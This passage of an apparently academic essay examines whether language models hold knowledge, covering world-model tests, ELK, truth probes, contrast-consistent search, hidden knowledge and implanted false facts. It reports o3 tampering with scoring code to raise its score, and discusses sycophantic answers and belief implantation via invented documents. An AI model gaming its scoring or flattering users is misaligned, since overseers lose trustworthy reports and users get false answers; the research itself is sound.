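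Some failures may come from a separate weakness. A model that reads text as word pieces has no direct access to how words sound, so it may understand an ABAB scheme but be bad at finding rhymes, as a deaf poet might be. This explanation is less plausible for the failures in game theory. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but DeepSeek-R1's failures suggest that reasoning at length was not enough to solve the problem.

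The claim that people rarely fail in this way is doubtful. Around 1990, the physicist Eric Mazur gave his Harvard students questions about everyday situations, such as a heavy truck hitting a small car. Many could state Newton's third law, which says that the two exert equal forces on each other, but answered that the truck exerts the greater force. So a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too, which suggests that the models' failures are more like human ones than the word "Potemkin" implies.

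### Predictions and the world behind them

A system may predict something accurately without representing what produces it. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan until they could give valid directions between two junctions nearly every time. When the researchers then closed only 1% of the streets, one model's success rate fell to about 67%. Unlike Ada, who could find another way when her bridge closed, this model had apparently learned good routes without an accurate street map. A model trained on random routes did much better, perhaps because its training included many routes that drivers would normally avoid.

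In 2025 Vafa and colleagues proposed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way instead of another when the data allow both. The test has the following steps:

1. The researchers suppose that a certain hidden state explains the data. In the board game Othello, for example, it is the position of the pieces.
2. They give the trained model small new tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state.
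3. They check how the model extends these tasks to new cases. If it has learned to think in terms of the board, two different series of moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer.

The Othello models often generalised by grouping together positions that had the same legal next moves, even if the pieces were in different places. This is enough to predict a legal move, which is what their training had rewarded.

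In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples of the forces between the planets and the sun, and looked for a formula that fitted its new predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The general-purpose models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, also failed to apply Newton's law in a similar test, though models like these can easily state it.

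The orbit model may still have known something about planets. Astronomers predicted eclipses for many centuries before Newton, and it would be odd to say they didn't know when an eclipse was coming just because they were wrong about its cause. The test shows that the model lacked the kind of knowledge that would let it work out forces from positions. The general-purpose models may have had that knowledge but failed to recognise that it applied to a long list of numbers.

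People can also know a good deal about a place while having a flawed mental map of it. In 1978 Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that most people wrongly placed San Diego west of Reno, apparently because California is mostly west of Nevada. Such people can still drive from one city to the other. Testing whether a language model can find a route around a closed street is therefore fairer than requiring a perfect map, provided the model is told which street is closed.

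### Reasoning correctly and choosing badly

An agent may draw the right conclusion and still not act on it. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models with a game. A player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with a different average payout, and tries to earn as much as possible. Pressing only the button that has paid best so far is risky, because a better one may have paid poorly at first by chance.

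A standard rule for choosing a button adds a bonus to each button's average payout, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. Suppose button A has paid 5 on average and gets a bonus of 1, while button B has paid 4 and gets a bonus of 3. The totals are 6 and 7, so the player should press B. The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to calculate these totals and act on them. Its written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even in those cases, it pressed the button with the highest total only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the one that had paid best so far.

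Something seems to have overridden the model's conclusion. Part of the cause might be a learned habit of continuing patterns, since Schmied and colleagues also found that the smallest model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the record of the game. Models made better decisions after the researchers trained them by rewarding the results of their choices. In noughts and crosses, one model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

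People also sometimes fail to act on what they know. In 1994 Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people money if they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl without looking. Many chose a bowl with nine red beans in a hundred over one with a single red bean in ten. Some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

A model's actions can also differ from what it says because it is pursuing a different goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes raised its score on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code. When METR asked about this, the model acknowledged that it wasn't what the user wanted. A student who cheats in an exam also knows that the examiner disapproves. The model may have competently used what it had learned about the user's wishes to pursue a high score. We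 could count this as a failure to use knowledge only if we assumed that the model was trying to do what the user wanted.

### Broersen's argument

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that such gaps are inevitable in systems trained to predict text. He is willing to treat what a chatbot states as its knowledge, but he denies that this knowledge ever guides its behaviour. In his main example, chess, a chatbot can recite the rules perfectly and play well for a while, then make an illegal move. It can also recommend an opening against a certain player, but it may not use that opening when its opponent claims to be that player.

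In his view, a chatbot's statements about the rules usually agree with its moves because the model learned both by imitating people, who wrote about the rules and also followed them. More training will make the two agree more closely without making either depend on the other.

To show that what a model says is independent of what it does, Broersen imagines training one on books that misstate the rules of chess but describe games played by the real ones. The model would learn to recite the false rules and play by the true ones. Nothing in its training would reveal the contradiction, which a human reader would notice immediately. Broersen thinks we could do the same for almost any behaviour, including ethics.

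The thought experiment shows that training a model to predict text doesn't guarantee a connection between its statements and its behaviour, but not that such training can never produce one. In ordinary books, the rules help to predict the moves, especially in unusual positions, so training could favour a model that uses them. In Broersen's books the stated rules would be useless for predicting moves, so we should expect a model to learn to ignore them. A child who grew up among people who recited one set of rules and played by another might also learn to ignore the recited rules. To conclude from the imaginary case that real models only imitate patterns would be close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

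Broersen also concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt let stated knowledge affect behaviour, though he thinks that this creates other disconnects. The concession matters more now that many models write out their reasoning before they act. Such a model can recall the rule for castling, write it down, and then choose its move with the written rule as part of its input. Writing out the reasoning wasn't always enough for the Gemma models, but rewarding good choices improved their decisions. In a chess tournament that Google's Kaggle platform held in August 2025, the model Kimi K2 lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves, while o3, which its developers had trained to reason at length, won the tournament.

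Broersen could reply that better play only hides the disconnect. He says that behaviour is based on knowledge if it would have been different had the knowledge been different, so the best test is to change what a model has learned to state and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Berglund and colleagues did this in another 2023 study. They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, one of which always replied in German, but gave them no examples of its replies. When asked to play that chatbot, some models answered in German. Larger models did better, and the method worked only when the training text included many paraphrases of each description. Broersen's claim that the disconnect is fundamental therefore looks too strong, because training on statements can change behaviour, though it did so unreliably in those models.

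He also answers the objection that people are inconsistent too, by arguing that a person whose words and actions conflict will, when told so, give reasons or excuses and then change one or the other. A chatbot apologises because it was trained to, and often makes the same mistake again. This overstates the difference, since the prejudiced professor Juliet may go on treating her students unfairly however often someone points it out, and some coding agents correct their own programs. But a correction during a conversation usually leaves the model's settings unchanged. If a colleague tells Ada on Tuesday that she is driving towards a closed bridge, she will probably remember on Wednesday, whereas a model with no record of the conversation may repeat its mistake.

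## Tests that look inside language models

Suppose a language model's prompt contains the notice about the bridge and an instruction to tell drivers that every road is open, so the model answers "open" when a driver asks about the bridge. That answer doesn't show whether the model has registered the closure, just as Ada's lie to her rival wouldn't show that she knew about it. Another model has no information about this bridge and answers "closed" only because that is the usual answer. An examiner could ask both models more questions, but instructions or training may affect those answers too.

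Psychologists have tried measuring sweat on people's skin, but the results were hard to interpret. A language model is easier to examine because anyone with a copy can record every number it computes while producing an answer. These numbers are called *activations*. Each layer of the network produces a long list of them for every piece of the text, and the next layer takes those lists as input. Finding out what the numbers represent is harder than recording them.

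### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of how to elicit latent knowledge from AI systems in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a system has but doesn't report.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system followed a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the video shows the diamond still on its pedestal. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it kept showing the diamond in place. People would approve such a plan because the predicted video looks fine. Yet the predictor could hardly have got the video right without working out, in some form,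 that somebody would tamper with the camera.

An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra network that takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers for simple plans whose results are easy to see, but two different kinds of reporter would get all these questions right. A *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and people can't provide the right answers for training in those cases. If people made mistakes in the simple cases, training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the mistakes.

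Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposed solution, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two videos look the same but the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other, only the translator's answers would differ, not the simulator's. But a reporter could also get this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and picking any situation that fits the video, so that its answers would vary without depending on what had happened to the diamond.

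### How researchers train a probe

The usual tool for reading a model's activations is a *probe*, a simple classifier separate from the model. To train one that detects truth, researchers follow these steps:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last word.
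3. They adjust the probe until it gives high values to the true statements and low values to the false ones.
4. They test it on statements that they left out of step 3.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In symbols, *p* = σ(θ·φ + *b*), where φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, *b* the constant, and σ the function that does the conversion. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A statement with activations of 3 and 1 would total 1.5, which σ converts to 0.82, and one with activations of 1 and 2 would total −1.5, which σ converts to 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements generally lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

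Researchers often score probes by their AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A high score shows that the activations carry information about which of the test statements are true, but the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with truth in those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give an example from their earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained successful probes on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes may have mostly detected whether a sentence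 combined things that belong together, such as "Paris" and "France".

### Contrast-consistent search

People label the statements used to train an ordinary probe, so the probe may learn to predict what people think. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. They relied on the logical rule that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

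Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers record the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then adjust the probe to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average. Here *y* is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version, and *n* the probability it gives to the "No" version:

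loss = [*y* − (1 − *n*)]² + [the smaller of *y* and *n*]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. If *y* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero only when the probe gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other.

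The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. On average over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. It seemed possible to find out what information a model held even when its answers were wrong.

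Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from other properties. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of words, giving 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, although its values had nothing to do with the right answers. The same is true of any other yes-or-no property of a question. The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which property the method finds in practice.

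Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%). In many runs, the probe instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probe then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the truth about the review, much like the human simulator. Simpler methods that ignore logical consistency and look for the largest differences among the activations behaved similarly. They concluded that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

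*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair. It points out that contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference, the final "Yes" or "No", and then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge. The repair sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, which can remove distractions like "Banana". But it doesn't distinguish what the model has registered from what the model represents a character as thinking.

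The later studies of truth directions discussed here mostly returned to labelled statements, but used more varied ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one task failed on others but did better after training on more than 40 datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: those true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a story, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes almost entirely failed to detect *sycophantic* answers, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, with an AUC of about 0.55. Similar probes reached 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards, so that training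 seems to have changed how the model represents such answers.

A probe trained on every kind of statement, including the sycophantic ones, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of the two.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

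*Accuracy* requires the probe's values to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. *Coherence* requires the values to be consistent with logic and with what the sentences mean. If the value for "Paris is in France" is high, the value for "Paris is not in France" should be low, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get about the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the activations to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing text, as an agent relies on a belief.

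Each standard makes up for a weakness in the others. We can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where the true answer is usually also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. We can check coherence without knowing any answers. For example, the probability that the Milky Way has an odd number of stars and the probability that it has an even number should add up to 1. But what most people in the West believe is also fairly coherent, and so is what would be true in some imaginary world.

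Uniformity is the least convincing standard as a condition for having beliefs. A model could store facts about cities in one way and facts about numbers in another, and still use both sensibly. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard and accept that a model without a uniform representation might track the truth in some sense. They include it mainly because we want to apply probes to questions whose answers we don't know.

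The standard of use comes closest to what philosophers mean by the functional role of belief. A model's activations could carry accurate information that never affects its behaviour, like the video recorder on Flint's go-kart. Accuracy alone can't rule this out, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Intervening on activations

In an *intervention*, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, changes the activations at one layer, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction, towards "false". If the model was using this representation as a belief, it should now recommend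 the newspaper, which offers some shelter.

If the answer only gets worse, the evidence is weaker, because a large change anywhere in a network may damage it. The researcher should therefore also try a shift of the same size in a random direction, and check that answers about unrelated things stay the same.

Some representations are easy to test this way. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on the moves of Othello games and found that a probe could recover the position of the pieces. When they changed the activations to represent one piece as the other colour, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, and found that shifting the activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

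For beliefs in general, we often don't know how a model's output should change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two will write very different things. To test whether a model uses a belief, we therefore have to assume something about its aims, just as researchers running devaluation experiments assume that a hungry rat wants food.

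Ying and colleagues describe a truth direction that seems to meet the standard of accuracy but not that of use. A probe trained on every kind of statement separated true statements from false ones very well in every kind. But shifting the model's activations along the general truth direction made it slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones, while shifting them along a more specialised direction made it better. They suggest that the model encodes the general direction but may not use it to produce truthful answers. The evidence for this is only fairly good, because a shift of a different size or at another layer might have improved the answers.

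Successful interventions also need careful interpretation, because a strong shift may override the model's normal mechanism, as the Eiffel Tower edits may have done. The best evidence would be one small change with many suitable effects. Suppose a researcher found the activations that record the closure of Ada's bridge and changed them to record that it was open. If the model then sent drivers over the bridge, predicted that a colleague's bus would be on time and stopped warning people to leave early, one state would very probably underlie all three. This would support Davies's condition of causal systematicity, and the evidence would go beyond that condition if the model also used the state differently for different aims. But the result would be the same if the model had got the closure from last year's notice, in which case it would not have known that the bridge was closed.

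### Hidden factual knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models store more facts than they express. To measure knowledge of a fact, they used a scoring method to score right and wrong answers to a question, then paired every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. *K* is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

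External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model gives to words. Gekhman and colleagues used the probability that the model would produce an answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal method was a linear probe on the activations for a question and answer together. They count a model as having *hidden knowledge* if its average *K* is clearly higher with the internal method than with any external one.

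The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model judged which answers were right. If the reference answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list of answers. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

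One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
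| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe scored the right answer higher in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but that term is too strong, because the probe gave the best answer a score of only 0.465, and a person that unsure wouldn't have settled the question. In this example, a probe that merely favoured answers containing a word from the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly.

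The overall results are more persuasive. The probe's average *K* was higher than that of every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average it was 40% higher than the best external method's, as 0.7 is to 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no right answer had come up in any wording.

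These cases resemble Lucille, who couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child but agreed immediately that it was Gretl, except that Lucille recognised the answer herself. The closest equivalent for a model is its probability of replying "True" when asked to judge an answer. This ranked answers better than the probability of producing them but worse than the probe did, so the probe found information that the model did not use even when judging the answer. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the probe has shown accuracy but not use. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test related facts, such as whether a model that links Paris with being the capital of France also links it with being in France.

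Some knowledge that seems hidden in a model is visible in its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time, yet a probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

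Villuri and colleagues then compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The score for "yes" was always higher, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and this margin had an AUC of 0.89. Counting only the larger margins as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Giving the model four worked examples had much the same effect. In a larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

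A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change that order. A more relevant finding is that when models wrote their own answers to questions, ten simple features of the visible text predicted which answers were right at least as well as the probes did. Gekhman and colleagues' probe may partly rely on such features too, although comparing answers of the same type to the same question reduced this risk.

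To remove these clues, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. The false positions were the true end points of other paths, so a position by itself could not show whether it was false. On long paths, neither the margin (0.54) nor the probe (0.58) did much better than chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the activations held some information that the output lacked.

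Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives, and the examiner looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto's method shows a model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's activations to find which one it recognises. For eight models, the method found the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 70–87%, compared with 28–40% for questions the models had no knowledge of and 25% for guessing. The score stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell to the level of an unknown question after training designed to remove the knowledge. The experiment on people's own voices lacked this useful check. But as in that experiment, the response might reflect only familiarity.

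### Implanted facts

Researchers usually don't know where a model got a particular fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They then tested how deeply the model believed them. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

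The study compared three methods: stating the claim convincingly in the prompt, editing a small part of the network directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted. These documents included news articles and textbook passages, and were mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

To test generality, they gave the model tasks that the claim should affect. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use 450°F when it wrote a program for a smart oven. The claim should also affect its advice on bakery safety and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and invented documents usually had these effects, except with the most absurd claims. Direct editing mostly didn't, as the earlier tests of what edited models infer about Ben's family would suggest.

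The methods differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on invented documents usually defended it, sometimes with supporting details from those documents. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning made hardly any difference.

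Even the trained models could be inconsistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the model's access table has the false law in one row and the true law in another, so there is no simple answer to which one it believes.

Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. Whether a model had been prompted with the false claim or trained on documents containing it, the probes usually classified that claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But the prompted models quickly abandoned the same claims. A probe may therefore show that a model currently treats a claim as true, perhaps only because of the prompt, without showing how easily the model would abandon it.

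For a stricter test, they used 60 claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and the other 20 were facts it had learned in the ordinary way. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the claims and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each claim. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it failed on all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about recent events before then. Even where it succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

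The claims that the probe missed show a limit on what researchers can establish by looking inside a model. The model didn't know that Indonesia had withdrawn its application, because Indonesia hadn't, but the probe could not distinguish this claim from things the model did know. If Indonesia had happened to withdraw, the model's belief would have been true by luck, like Ada's when she read last year's notice, because the researchers would have invented the same documents either way.

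Resistance to challenge is also a doubtful sign of knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on invented documents with the relevant claim in its prompt, so that it learns to treat claims placed there as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but when somebody argued with the model over several turns, it gave up the claims more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. The claims were false, though, and a sensible person would also abandon a false claim after hearing good arguments, so giving them up is doubtful evidence of a shallower belief. If a colleague pointed out that Ada's notice was a year old, she ought to stop relying on it, however much she had planned around the closure.
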